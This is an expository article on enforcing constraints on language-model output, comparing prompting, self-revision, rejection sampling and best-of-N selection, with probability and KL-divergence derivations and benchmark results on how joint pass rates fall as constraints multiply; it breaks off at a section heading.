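# Prompting and reranking versus token-level control for enforcing complex constraints on language model output

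## Target distributions and what counts as control

Constrained text generation is the task of getting a language model to produce text with properties fixed in advance. Software may accept only a well-formed database query. An editor may want a summary under a hundred words, or a story that ends happily. People do this in roughly three ways: they state the requirement in the prompt, let the model write several drafts and keep one that passes, or change the odds of each word as the model picks it.

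Prompting and reranking are hard to compare with token-level control, partly because "control" can mean different things. The 2022 paper on DOC, a system for writing long stories, describes the control strength of prompting and reranking as limited. Whether that is right depends on how strength is defined, and the obvious definitions can give different answers for the same system.

### How a model writes

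A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary that often exceeds 100,000 entries. Given the text so far, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. In the standard design, which *Vocabulary Expansion of Large Language Models via Kullback-Leibler-Based Self-Distillation* (2025) describes, the network condenses the text so far into a single vector, and a token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the token's own vector. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 in a three-token vocabulary become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

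A sampler draws one token at random according to the softmax probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a special end token. Most samplers also have a temperature setting, and higher temperatures make the draw more random (Wang, Xu and colleagues, *Beyond Tokens*, 2026). A temperature of 1 leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

The probabilities multiply. If the model gives "The" a probability of 0.2 as the first token, and gives "cat" 0.05 once "The" is in place, then one output in a hundred begins "The cat". Carrying the product through to the end token gives the probability of one complete text:

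$$P(x) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots P(x_n \mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$$

*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a probability distribution over finished texts. The base distribution is the model's distribution for a given prompt, before any further control. Nobody can write it out in full, since the set of possible texts is infinite. Estimating a property of the whole distribution, such as how often the outputs rhyme, normally requires drawing samples and counting.

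### The target distribution

A constraint is a property that the finished text must have. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) represents it as a function c(x) that returns 1 if the complete text x has the property and 0 if it does not. For properties that come in degrees, *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) uses a function that can return any non-negative score. The paper multiplies the scores when there are several constraints, so a single zero rules a text out.

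Always meeting the constraint is a weak demand by itself. A model that printed the same valid sentence every time would satisfy it, as Kim, Thonet and colleagues point out in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024). What one usually wants is the model as it was, minus the failures. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, had already put the goal in this form: meet the constraints while moving as little as possible from the original model. The distribution that does so is the target distribution:

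$$P(x \mid c) = \frac{P(x)\,c(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x P(x)\,c(x)$$

Multiplying by c(x) sets the probability of every failing text to zero. Dividing by Z rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one without changing their ratios, so a valid text that was twice as likely as another still is. For a yes-or-no constraint, Z is the pass probability, the chance that one complete output from the base distribution meets every constraint. Drawing outputs until one passes takes 1/Z draws on average.

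Suppose a model writes five binary digits, each a fair coin flip, so that all 32 strings have probability 1/32. The constraint is that a string starting with 0 may continue only with 0, while a string starting with 1 may continue with any digits. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) pairs this grammar with a model that has unequal odds; *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the equal odds assumed here. All sixteen strings that start with 1 pass, but only 00000 passes among the sixteen that start with 0. The pass probability is therefore 17/32, or about 0.53, and the target distribution gives each valid string probability (1/32) ÷ (17/32) = 1/17. Under the target, 00000 appears about 6% of the time, and the first digit is 1 with probability 16/17.

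In this toy case anyone can list the strings and sample from the target directly, but in general there is no such shortcut. Kim and colleagues prove that, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, some combinations of a model and a constraint have a target that no efficient token-by-token model can reproduce. In outline, the proof takes a base model that writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed answer, and a constraint that quickly checks the answer. A token-by-token model that matched the target would give non-zero probability to exactly the puzzles that have a solution, so its probabilities would reveal whether any given puzzle has one. Every practical method therefore either approximates the target or is exact but may take very long.

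### The distance to the target

KL divergence measures how far one distribution Q has moved from another, P:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

In words: draw texts from Q, note how many times likelier each one is under Q than under P, and average the logarithms. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For the target distribution the calculation is short. Every text it can produce is exactly 1/Z times likelier than it was under the base distribution, so the logarithm is the same for all of them, and

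$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid c) \,\|\, P\big) = -\log Z$$

The distance from the base distribution to the target is the negative log of the pass probability. The table applies this to the five-digit example, a round figure of one pass in fifty, and three measured cases. The story and "amazing" rows come from Kim and colleagues. The last row comes from *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, in which Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked the open model Qwen3-8B for balanced strings of parentheses.

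| Constraint | Pass probability | Distance to target (nats) | Average draws per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five digits, only 0 after a leading 0 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 1.9 |
| One pass in fifty | 0.02 | 3.9 | 50 |
| Story with a bleak opening ends on a very positive sentence (GPT-2) | 0.005 | 5.3 | 200 |
| 30-token text contains "amazing" (Gemma-2B) | 0.0023 | 6.1 | 435 |
| Balanced parentheses (Qwen3-8B) | about 0.0000001 | 16 | 10 million |

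The number of draws is the exponential of the number of nats, so it grows much faster. Small pass probabilities are also hard to measure. If the true probability is 0.02, a batch of 100 samples will contain no passes about 13% of the time.

### Three meanings of strength

In its simplest sense, control means the pass rate, the share of the method's outputs that meet the constraints. It can also mean how far the method moves the output distribution from the base distribution, measured by KL divergence. A third meaning is fidelity, or how close the output distribution is to the target distribution.

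For a method that always passes, a simple identity ties distance to fidelity. Such a method produces only valid texts, so the logarithm in the KL formula splits in two:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathrm{KL}\big(Q \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid c)\big) - \log Z$$

The distance moved is the distance the constraint required plus the amount by which the method missed the target. For example, a program that answers the five-digit task by printing 10101 every time has a pass rate of 100%. It has moved log 32, or 3.47 nats, from the base distribution, the maximum possible here. The constraint required only 0.63 of those nats. The other 2.83 come from never printing the other sixteen valid strings. The program therefore has the highest possible score on both pass rate and distance moved, even though no method that always passes could be farther from the target.

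A method that sometimes fails can stay closer to the model's original distribution. Raising the pass rate from Z to r requires a KL divergence from that distribution of at least r log(r/Z) + (1−r) log((1−r)/(1−Z)) nats. Going from 2% to 50% requires at least 1.3 nats, and going from 2% to 90% requires at least 3.2, compared with 3.9 for a method that never fails.

The gap between pass rate and fidelity also appears in real models. In the "amazing" experiment, Kim and colleagues added a prompt that encouraged the word, then discarded the drafts that still lacked it. Far more drafts passed, but their distribution differed greatly from the target. "Amazing" appeared near the beginning, whereas its position in the target is spread fairly evenly. The drafts that passed were also more alike, with a score for shared two-word sequences rising from 0.315 to 0.438. The experiment used Gemma-2B, which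 is small by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a modern assistant.

Nie and colleagues found a more extreme case with token masking, which sets the probability of every rule-breaking next token to zero. All the parenthesis strings were valid, but their total variation distance from the target distribution reached 0.996, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). That is close to a worst case, because the model rarely balances its parentheses unaided. On small sets of valid JSON, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68, which is still large.

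The argument for fidelity to the target distribution is that the relative odds of valid outputs carry most of what the model has learned about good text. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) shows that if the desired texts all meet the constraint, switching from the base distribution to the target brings the model closer to them by exactly −log Z nats, however good or bad the model was to begin with. Loula and colleagues found that, across Python code, database queries, goal inference and molecule design, their best-performing methods also produced outputs closer to the target. Fidelity does not always matter, however. A person who needs one correctly formatted invoice has no use for the relative odds of the others.

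The base distribution depends on the prompt, so claims about fidelity mean little unless the reader knows which prompt defines the base. Kim and colleagues measured fidelity against the model without the encouraging prompt. If they had counted that prompt as part of the task, the prompted model would have been the base and would have shown no drift.

A method can also deliberately apply more control than is needed to match the target distribution. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) steers each token with a future predictor, a classifier that estimates from an unfinished text whether the finished text will satisfy the constraint. Yang and Klein note that multiplying the predictor's logits by a constant adjusts the strength of control, but they don't do this because it would depart from the target distribution. A useful measure of control strength therefore includes both the pass rate and the loss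 in quality.

### What makes constraints complex

The most familiar difficulty is the number of constraints. If each of m constraints holds with probability p, independently of the others, all of them hold with probability p^m. Ten constraints at 90% each give 35%, and twenty give 12%. A system can therefore have a high per-constraint pass rate, which counts each constraint separately, but a low joint pass rate, which is the share of outputs that meet every constraint. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that models passing 45% of individual constraints may get only 12% of complete tasks right.

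A single constraint can take more draws to satisfy than many constraints combined. Getting an output that contains the word "amazing" takes 435 draws, while satisfying fifty independent constraints that each hold nine times out of ten takes about 190.

Treating constraints as independent is a convenient simplification. Two constraints that each hold half the time may hold together half the time, if one implies the other, or never, if they conflict. Constraints that share variables can be especially hard to satisfy together, as in satisfiability puzzles, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that random puzzles with three variables per clause are hardest near 4.26 clauses per variable, where fixing one clause is apt to break another. Constraints in ordinary instructions are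 also linked. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for automated judges, sorts constraints into 54 detailed categories and has four more types for the ways they combine.

A constraint's range is the distance between the parts of a text it connects. A ban on one word concerns only a token or two, while a rhyme at the end of a line affects word choices well before it. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that must end in the word "love". Computing the exact probability of that ending requires summing over every possible sequence that leads to it, and for twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 there are on the order of 10^100 sequences.

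Constraints also differ in when a checker can detect failure. Yang and Klein call a rule "prefix-checkable" if one can guarantee success by never choosing a word that immediately violates it. A 200-word limit is prefix-checkable because a text breaks it as soon as word 201 appears. The five-digit rule is prefix-checkable too. But an unfinished text can break no rule and still have no sensible continuation. Lipkin and colleagues imagine a ban on words longer than five letters and a model that has just written "30-yr fixed mortg".

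Other constraints can be checked only when the text is complete, such as whether a program returns the right answer or whether the last sentence is cheerful. Some are matters of judgement whether or not the text is complete. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) separates hard constraints, such as length and format, which code can verify, from soft ones, such as style, which it has another language model judge. Ahmed and colleagues explain that soft constraints are hard to enforce token by token because the judge is usually a neural network that scores whole texts, and nobody knows an efficient way to update its score when a token is added. The judge can also be wrong, in which case the target distribution includes its mistakes.

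### What each method needs

Prompting needs only the ability to send text and read the reply. Rejection and reranking need many samples and a way to check or score finished drafts. Masking and token-level guidance need the logits, or at least the next-token probabilities, at every step. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, similarly divide the field into algorithms that work on next-token scores and algorithms that work on partial or complete texts. Yang and Klein's method needs the logits but not access to the model's weights. Commercial services do not always provide logits, and *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) had to rule out OpenAI's interface of the time for this reason.

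## Writing the constraints into the prompt

The easiest way to impose a constraint is to state it in the prompt. A line such as "use at most 200 words" adds only a few tokens and works through any interface. A strong model usually follows a single request like this, but compliance becomes less reliable as the number of constraints grows.

### What an instruction changes

Adding an instruction i to the prompt for a task t shifts the logits at every step, which changes the base distribution over finished texts, P(x | t), to P(x | t, i). This new distribution generally differs from the target distribution because it reflects whatever the model has learned to write after similar instructions.

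Language models learn to follow instructions during fine-tuning. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) traces this ability to two projects. For FLAN, Wei and colleagues trained a model on more than 60 tasks described in ordinary language. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on human demonstrations and then on human ratings. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. This training teaches a model to associate the phrase "at most 200 words" with short answers, but it does not give the model a mechanism for counting words.

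A prompt cannot guarantee that the output will meet a constraint. The softmax function never outputs exactly zero, so a text that breaks the rule keeps some probability however firmly the prompt forbids it. A prompt also has no numerical setting for how strongly to apply the constraint. A user can only add emphasis, such as capitals or the word "IMPORTANT" (a later section describes a way to build such a setting from the logits). Ordinary sampler settings are no substitute. In *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked models up to GPT-4 for sentences containing ten given keywords and varied the temperature and two other settings across wide ranges. Keyword coverage changed by no more than about four percentage points.

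The five-digit task shows that a prompt does not determine how closely a model's output matches the target. Suppose that a model, once told the rule, still picks its first digit by a fair coin flip, but after a leading 0 writes each further 0 with probability 0.9. Its pass rate rises from 53% to 83%, but 00000 makes up 40% of its valid strings, compared with 6% under the target. Another model given the same instruction might always start with 1. It would pass every time and be only 0.06 nats from the target, since 00000 is the only valid string it never writes. Both responses are reasonable readings of the instruction, and the user can't tell from the wording which one to expect.

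### Why ten easy constraints are hard together

Write A₁ to Aₘ for the events that each of m constraints holds. The chance that all of them hold is a chain of conditional probabilities:

$$P(A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_m) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_m \mid A_1,\dots,A_{m-1})$$

If the constraints are satisfied independently, each factor is that constraint's own pass rate, and equal rates p give the product rule p^m from the previous section. At 0.95 per constraint, ten constraints hold together 60% of the time and twenty 36%. Small gains in p make a large difference. The joint pass rate drops below one half at 7 constraints when p is 0.90, at 14 when p is 0.95, and at 69 when p is 0.99.

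Correlation between failures can raise or lower the share of outputs that meet every constraint. With ten constraints, each met 95% of the time, 95% of outputs are fully correct if all the failures fall in the same outputs, but only 50% are if no two failures share an output. In practice failures tend to cluster, because some prompts are harder than others. Suppose a model meets every constraint on half of its prompts and meets each one independently 90% of the time on the other half. Its average for each constraint is still 95%, but it meets all ten 67% of the time, compared with 60% if failures were independent across all prompts.

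Multiplying per-constraint pass rates can predict the joint pass rate much better when each rate is measured with the other constraints present. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten compatible instructions at once, checked the answers with code, and predicted the joint pass rate by multiplying individual rates. At ten instructions, the predictions were off by 0.34 on average when they used rates measured with each instruction alone, compared with 0.02 when they used rates measured with the other nine present. Adding other constraints can make a constraint much harder to satisfy. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a line-length limit in 99% of programs when that was the only style rule, but in 20% when there were five others. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figure fell from 97% to 2%.

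These models are old, but the method still applies. Anyone who wants to know whether a prompt with ten rules will work has to test the rules together or, with less effort, fit a curve to results from shorter lists. A logistic regression that used only the number of instructions, trained on prompts with up to nine, predicted the rate at which all ten were followed with an average error of 0.03.

### One to twelve constraints in a single request

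The most thorough measurement of this collapse is the Constraint Saturation Evaluation, which Mariya Vasileva presented in August 2026 in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*. A short program checks each of its 36 types of constraint, which range from avoiding a given word to solving a logic puzzle and printing the solution as JSON. Each prompt has a topic and one to twelve constraints in random order. One example requires a short essay on renewable energy with no letter "e", three paragraphs, no word over eight letters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Vasileva ran 4,527 prompts on 15 models, with 369,753 checks in total.

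The benchmark's software discards any set of constraints in which it finds a contradiction. It discarded about 32% of random sets of four and 98% of random sets of twelve. Those figures come from an artificial pool of constraints, but people who add rules to a long prompt over several months have no such filter, and some apparent failures to follow instructions may come from conflicting rules. Vasileva also included 444 deliberately impossible prompts, such as one that banned the letter "e" but required the word "telephone". No model passed any of them. In conflicts like this, models tended to include the required word and break the ban.

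On the solvable prompts, the average per-constraint pass rate with k constraints closely follows

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

Each constraint added to the prompt multiplies the average pass rate by 0.922. Vasileva fitted this curve to prompts with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. With eight constraints, models met about 41% of the individual constraints but met all eight only 5.7% of the time.

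That 5.7% is low, but it is about seventy times the 0.08% that the product rule gives for 41% (0.41 to the eighth power). Most of this gap comes from averaging over models and prompts that differ. At this level, GPT-5.5 met 80% of individual constraints and Kimi K2.6 met 15%. With rates this far apart, the eighth power of the average is far smaller than the average of the eighth powers. Applying the product rule to each model separately and then averaging gives about 1.5%. Differences between prompts plausibly account for much of the remaining gap, since some sets consist mostly of easy constraints.

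Within a response, constraint failures were nearly independent. Vasileva measured this with the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no outcomes that is 0 when two failures are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together. It averaged 0.067 over 601 pairs of constraints. The few high values had a mechanical cause. For example, an acrostic (a text whose sentence initials spell a word) fixes the number of sentences, so a wrong sentence count breaks both the acrostic and any explicit sentence limit. Because hardly any pairs interfere with each other, choosing compatible constraints does little to prevent the collapse.

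GPT-5.5, the strongest model, fell below a 50% joint pass rate at seven constraints, Claude 4.7 Opus at six, Gemini 3.1 Pro at four, and the other twelve models at three or fewer. These thresholds partly reflect the output limit, which was 4,096 tokens for most models. Some models used much of that on reasoning. Raising the limit to 16,384 moved Claude 4.7 Opus from tenth place to second, and a larger limit raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold from three constraints to five. The ranking is therefore less informative than the shape of the decline, which all 15 models shared.

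Models' ability to meet structural constraints, such as exact counts of words, sentences or paragraphs, declined twice as fast as their ability to meet lexical ones, which concern particular words or letters. Averaged over all prompt lengths, models avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time and included required words 80% of the time, but wrote a text with no repeated words only 28% of the time. They often came close on that last constraint, with an average partial score of 79%. Vasileva found that the size of this gap between partial and full success predicted how fast performance on a constraint would decline. The vulnerable constraints are those that a model must track through the whole text and that a single slip violates.

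### Constraints that arrive over a conversation

People seldom state all their requirements at once. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations in which constraints appear at different turns and the final reply must satisfy all of them. One part of the benchmark has 1,245 tasks, each with one to three format constraints that programs check. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had satisfied every constraint in at least one of eight tries, so impossible requests do not explain the low scores.

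Even so, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met all the constraints in only 48.4% of tasks, and the mean was 25.1%. The mean pass rate fell from 33.4% on tasks with one constraint to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Most models' pass rate with three constraints was about a third of their rate with one, whether that rate was 16% or 41%. For the two Gemini models, it was about half.

The constraints are fiddly. One requires a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters A to Z in order, and twelve of the models never produced one in 369 attempts. Another requires each sentence to start with the last word of the one before. Claude Opus 4.6 failed a task of this kind because one sentence ended in "sea" and the next began with "Sea-light".

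Unlike Vasileva, Xu and colleagues found no decline in the per-constraint rate, which stayed between 33% and 40%. However, they tested only one to three constraints, and their filter may also hide a decline. It keeps a set of three only if a strong model can satisfy all of them together, which favours easier constraints. The joint rate also exceeded the product rule's prediction, by 3 points at two constraints and 6 points at three. Xu and colleagues attribute this to some tasks making every constraint harder to satisfy, which concentrates failures in those tasks and raises the joint rate.

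Conversation length, by contrast, had no detectable effect between four and ten turns. Models satisfied constraints from the opening turn as often as those given just before the reply. But in SEQUOR, a benchmark of 50-turn conversations that Kutomanov reviews, accuracy on even a single constraint fell by more than 11% from the first turn to the last, and accuracy on several at once fell by more than 38%.

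The other part of COMPLEXIF covers requirements such as tone, persona and scope, and a language model judges most of the items. Models met 90.6% of these items individually, compared with 37.5% of the format constraints. But each task has 6.8 items on average, so a model that rarely misses an item can still often fail a task. Joint pass rates ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%, and the mean joint pass rate for tasks with 15 to 20 items was 28.3%.

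The format constraints came from a benchmark designed to be difficult, while the semantic items resemble everyday requests, so these figures don't establish that models handle meaning better than form. The scores also depend on the judge, and swapping one for another moved a model's joint score by 5 to 9 points, although the ranking of models hardly changed. In an earlier comparison by Harada and colleagues, GPT-4o as judge passed 66% of answers to prompts with ten instructions, while the programs passed 21%. A high pass rate from a model judge may partly reflect violations that the judge missed.

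### From ten rules to hundreds

Production prompts can hold far more than twelve rules. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (July 2026), Eliav tested five models on writing a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were the same every time: a word range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest named words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5, which is newer than the Claude models in the other two benchmarks, followed every rule in 94% of its essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. No other model exceeded 2% with 80 rules.

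The product rule helps to separate the effect of having more rules from the effect of each rule becoming harder to keep. If failures are independent, a 94% joint rate over 10 rules implies about 99.4% per rule. At that rate, all 40 rules would be kept together 77% of the time. The observed 24% implies only 96.5% per rule, so the individual rules also became harder to keep. The true effect of a longer list on each rule may be even larger, because the five fixed rules are harder than the others and make up half of the shortest list but only an eighth of the list of 40.

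The table shows that results from different studies are hard to compare by number alone. Each row gives the best joint pass rate that any model reached.

| Constraints | How many | Best joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five fixed rules plus words to include or avoid (Eliav) | 10 | 94% (Claude Sonnet 5) |
| The same | 40 | 31% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| Mixed, from forbidden words to logic puzzles (Vasileva) | 7 | below 50% (GPT-5.5) |
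| Difficult format rules in a conversation (Xu and colleagues) | 3 | 32% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Tone, persona, scope and similar (Xu and colleagues) | 15–20 | 51% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

Ten rules about individual words can be easier for a model to follow than three about sentence structure. So a statement such as "models can follow about six instructions" means little without a description of the instructions.

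Kutomanov tries to get around this by using a uniform unit of load, a rule that replaces one word with another in meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could hold about 37 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. If the errors were independent, a text that used each rule once would come out fully correct only about 15% of the time. Per-constraint accuracy also differs from full compliance in IFScale, a 2025 benchmark in Kutomanov's review that asks for a business report containing up to 500 given words. The best of 20 models included 68% of the 500, and a model with that per-constraint rate would essentially never include all of them.

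### Wording, order and placement

People usually try rewording the prompt first because it takes little effort, and it can affect the result. Kutomanov describes work by Dong and colleagues, who presented each task in several close variants and gave credit only if a model solved all of them. Scores fell by as much as 62% relative to the ordinary test, and by 18% for GPT-5, the most robust model. A prompt that works once may have succeeded only because of its exact wording, so it is worth trying a few paraphrases before relying on it.

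General advice about layout has weaker support. Eliav wrote the same rules as a markdown list, plain text, prose and a table. Markdown had no reliable advantage, and one open model did slightly better with plain text. The differences were small except for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 40 rules, its adherence was 18 points lower for prose than for plain text, apparently because fragments of its internal checking leaked into the answer in place of the essay. Moving the rules from the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to Sonnet 5, with shifts of up to 9 points at 160 rules. A team can only find out which layout suits its model by testing different layouts.

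The evidence on whether the order of constraints matters is mixed. *Order Matters* (2025) rearranged the constraints within a request and found that models did best when the hardest came first. In earlier keyword tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured words near the start of the list, while LLaMA2-7b favoured those near the end. But Vasileva shuffled the constraints in every prompt and found almost no link between a constraint's position and its pass rate. Order probably matters little with a dozen constraints or fewer on a recent model. It may matter more in long lists. In IFScale, models broke later instructions more often than earlier ones, and the difference was largest at 150 to 200 instructions.

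Repeating the constraints helps more clearly when they are scattered through a long conversation. Kutomanov cites MMMT-IF, a 2024 benchmark with dialogues of up to 20 turns, in which restating every constraint at the end of the input raised the share met by 22 points on average. The model no longer has to find the constraints in the conversation, though it still has to satisfy them all.

### Splitting the task

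Another way to handle a long list of constraints is to impose them in stages. Li and colleagues did this for keywords with a program that checks which words a draft has missed, prompts the model for a second text that needs to include only the missing words, and has the model merge the two. For recipes that had to use 15 given ingredients, the method raised the joint pass rate from 5% to 98% for LLaMA2-7b and from 54% to 100% for GPT-3.5.

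Keyword constraints are well suited to splitting because text can be added without removing the keywords already there. A word limit or a fixed number of paragraphs is harder to split, since two texts that each meet the limit will usually break it when joined. Splitting works best when each constraint applies to its own part of the output, such as one section of a report. Some constraints can also be left out of the prompt. If every answer must end with the same legal notice, for example, ordinary code can append it.

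### Reasoning effort

Most current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which helps on these tasks. When Xu and colleagues turned reasoning on for Qwen3.5 27B, the joint pass rate on format constraints rose from 22.3% to 37.6%. For the 9B version, it rose from 16.0% to 28.0%. For GPT-OSS 120B, which has graded reasoning settings, the rate was 12.7% at low effort, 16.5% at medium and 23.1% at high. By comparison, moving from the 4B to the 27B version of Qwen3.5 without reasoning gained only about 7 points. But reasoning also increased Qwen's average output from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100.

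Asking for a plan does not have the same effect. Vasileva told three models to plan before writing and compared them with controls that had the same token allowance. Each added constraint reduced the per-constraint rate to 95.2% of its previous value with a plan and 94.8% without one. Two of the models followed the planning instruction every time, so failure to follow it doesn't explain the result. The strongest model did slightly worse with a plan.

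The two findings are compatible because a reasoning model can use thousands of extra tokens to draft, count and revise before it gives its final answer, whereas a plan made in advance cannot catch mistakes made while writing. This favours raising the reasoning setting and leaving a generous output limit over writing elaborate planning instructions.

### A revision pass

A user can also ask the model to check its draft and fix it. Vasileva tried this on three models, with no outside checker. The joint pass rate did not change for Claude 4.7 Opus, but rose by 3.7 points for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Self-correction moved the 50% threshold by one or two constraints at most, about as much as five fresh attempts did. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) also found gains over plain prompting, most consistently on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, but recorded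 cases where models revised too much.

Models that revise their own drafts seem to fail mainly at detecting violations. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) trained a model to draft, review its draft against a constraint and revise. The trained model followed this procedure in 92% of responses. It missed most violations, but often corrected the ones it found.

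A small calculation shows how much this costs. Let J be the joint pass rate of the drafts, d the share of faulty drafts that the review catches, f the share of those that the revision fixes, and b the share of good drafts that it spoils. The rate after revision is

$$J' = J(1-b) + (1-J)\,d\,f$$

If a model meets each of ten constraints 95% of the time, J is 0.60. Suppose it then revises its drafts and fixes 90% of the faulty ones it catches. If it catches 30% of the faulty drafts and spoils 2% of the good ones, revision raises the joint rate to 70%. If a program does the checking instead, catching every faulty draft and leaving the good ones alone, the rate reaches 96%. The values of d, f and b are invented, but they illustrate why adding a checker can help more than improving the model's ability to fix drafts.

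The checker should also report which constraint the output violates. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) connected GPT-4.1 to a verifier that identifies the violated constraint. The model fixed a travel plan that broke a dietary rule in one round with this feedback, but one instruction took 11 rounds when the verifier reported only that the output had failed. This fits earlier work on self-correction reviewed in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), which found that models may fail to improve their answers when they revise their reasoning without outside feedback, and that the quality of the feedback limits how well they repair code.

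Even with good feedback, fixing one violation can cause another. For example, cutting a text to 200 words may delete a required keyword. The repair prompt in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) is meant to prevent this. It includes the original request, the draft, a list of the violated rules, and an instruction to change only what is necessary without breaking any rule the draft already satisfies. The model may not follow that instruction, so the program has to check every constraint again after each revision.

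## Rejecting and reranking finished drafts

If a program can check drafts, the model does not have to revise the ones that fail. The program can discard a failed draft and have the model start again from the same prompt, or collect several drafts and keep the best one.

### Drawing until a draft passes

Rejection sampling draws a complete text x from the base distribution, evaluates c(x), and returns x if the result is 1. If the result is 0, it discards x and draws again. A given valid text x comes out on the first try with probability P(x). It comes out on the second with probability (1 − Z)P(x), since the first draft has to fail, and so on. Adding up all the tries gives

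$$P(x)\left[1+(1-Z)+(1-Z)^2+\cdots\right]=\frac{P(x)}{Z}$$

which is the target distribution. The method is exact, and running it requires no knowledge of P(x) or Z.

A run takes 1/Z drafts on average, or about 1.9 in the five-digit task, but runs vary a lot. If one draft in fifty passes, the mean is 50 drafts, but half of all runs finish within 35, and one in twenty takes about 150 or more.

The result is exact only relative to the prompt, because rejection preserves the prompted model's odds among valid strings. The model that was given the five-digit rule but still chose its first digit with even odds needs 1.2 drafts on average, yet 00000 still makes up 40% of its accepted output instead of the target's 6%. A prompt that raises the pass probability reduces the number of drafts needed, but rejection does not remove any skew the prompt introduces.

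### A fixed number of drafts

Most systems set a limit on the number of tries. Best-of-N sampling draws N drafts, scores each and keeps the highest. With an exact checker as the scorer, it succeeds whenever at least one draft passes. If one draft passes with probability p, that happens with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

When best-of-N succeeds, the kept draft is an exact sample from the target distribution, provided the program takes the first passing draft or picks one at random. When it fails, it returns an ordinary failed draft. Selection with an exact checker therefore shifts the output distribution by the smallest KL divergence possible for the pass rate it reaches.

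Scorers that grade by degree rarely produce ties, and a short calculation then gives the divergence. Rank each possible draft by the share of the base distribution that scores below it. A single draft's rank is uniform between 0 and 1, and the highest of N ranks has density Nu^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

$$\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence of best-of-N, although many papers had treated it as exact. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when every output is improbable and N is not too large. In the five-digit task with 100 drafts, the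 formula gives 3.6 nats, but the true divergence with an exact checker levels off at 0.63, because by then practically every result is valid and there is nothing left to select for.

The bound also shows that selection moves a distribution slowly. Selecting from a thousand drafts can shift it by at most 5.9 nats, which is less than the 6.1 nats between Gemma-2B's ordinary output and texts containing "amazing", and far less than the 16 nats that balanced parentheses require.

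The DOC paper's remark that reranking has limited control strength therefore needs a qualification. If the checker is exact and p is above zero, the pass rate approaches 100% and the output distribution approaches the target as N grows. For rare constraints, however, the number of drafts needed is prohibitively large.

In the Constraint Saturation Evaluation, the average rate of meeting all eight constraints at once was 5.7%. If every prompt had this pass rate and drafts were independent, at least one of five drafts would pass 25% of the time, and raising that to 95% would take 52 drafts. A program that stops at the first passing draft, with a limit of 52, would write about 17 drafts per prompt on average. Writing all 52 in parallel is faster but gives up this saving.

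### Why retries on one prompt fail together

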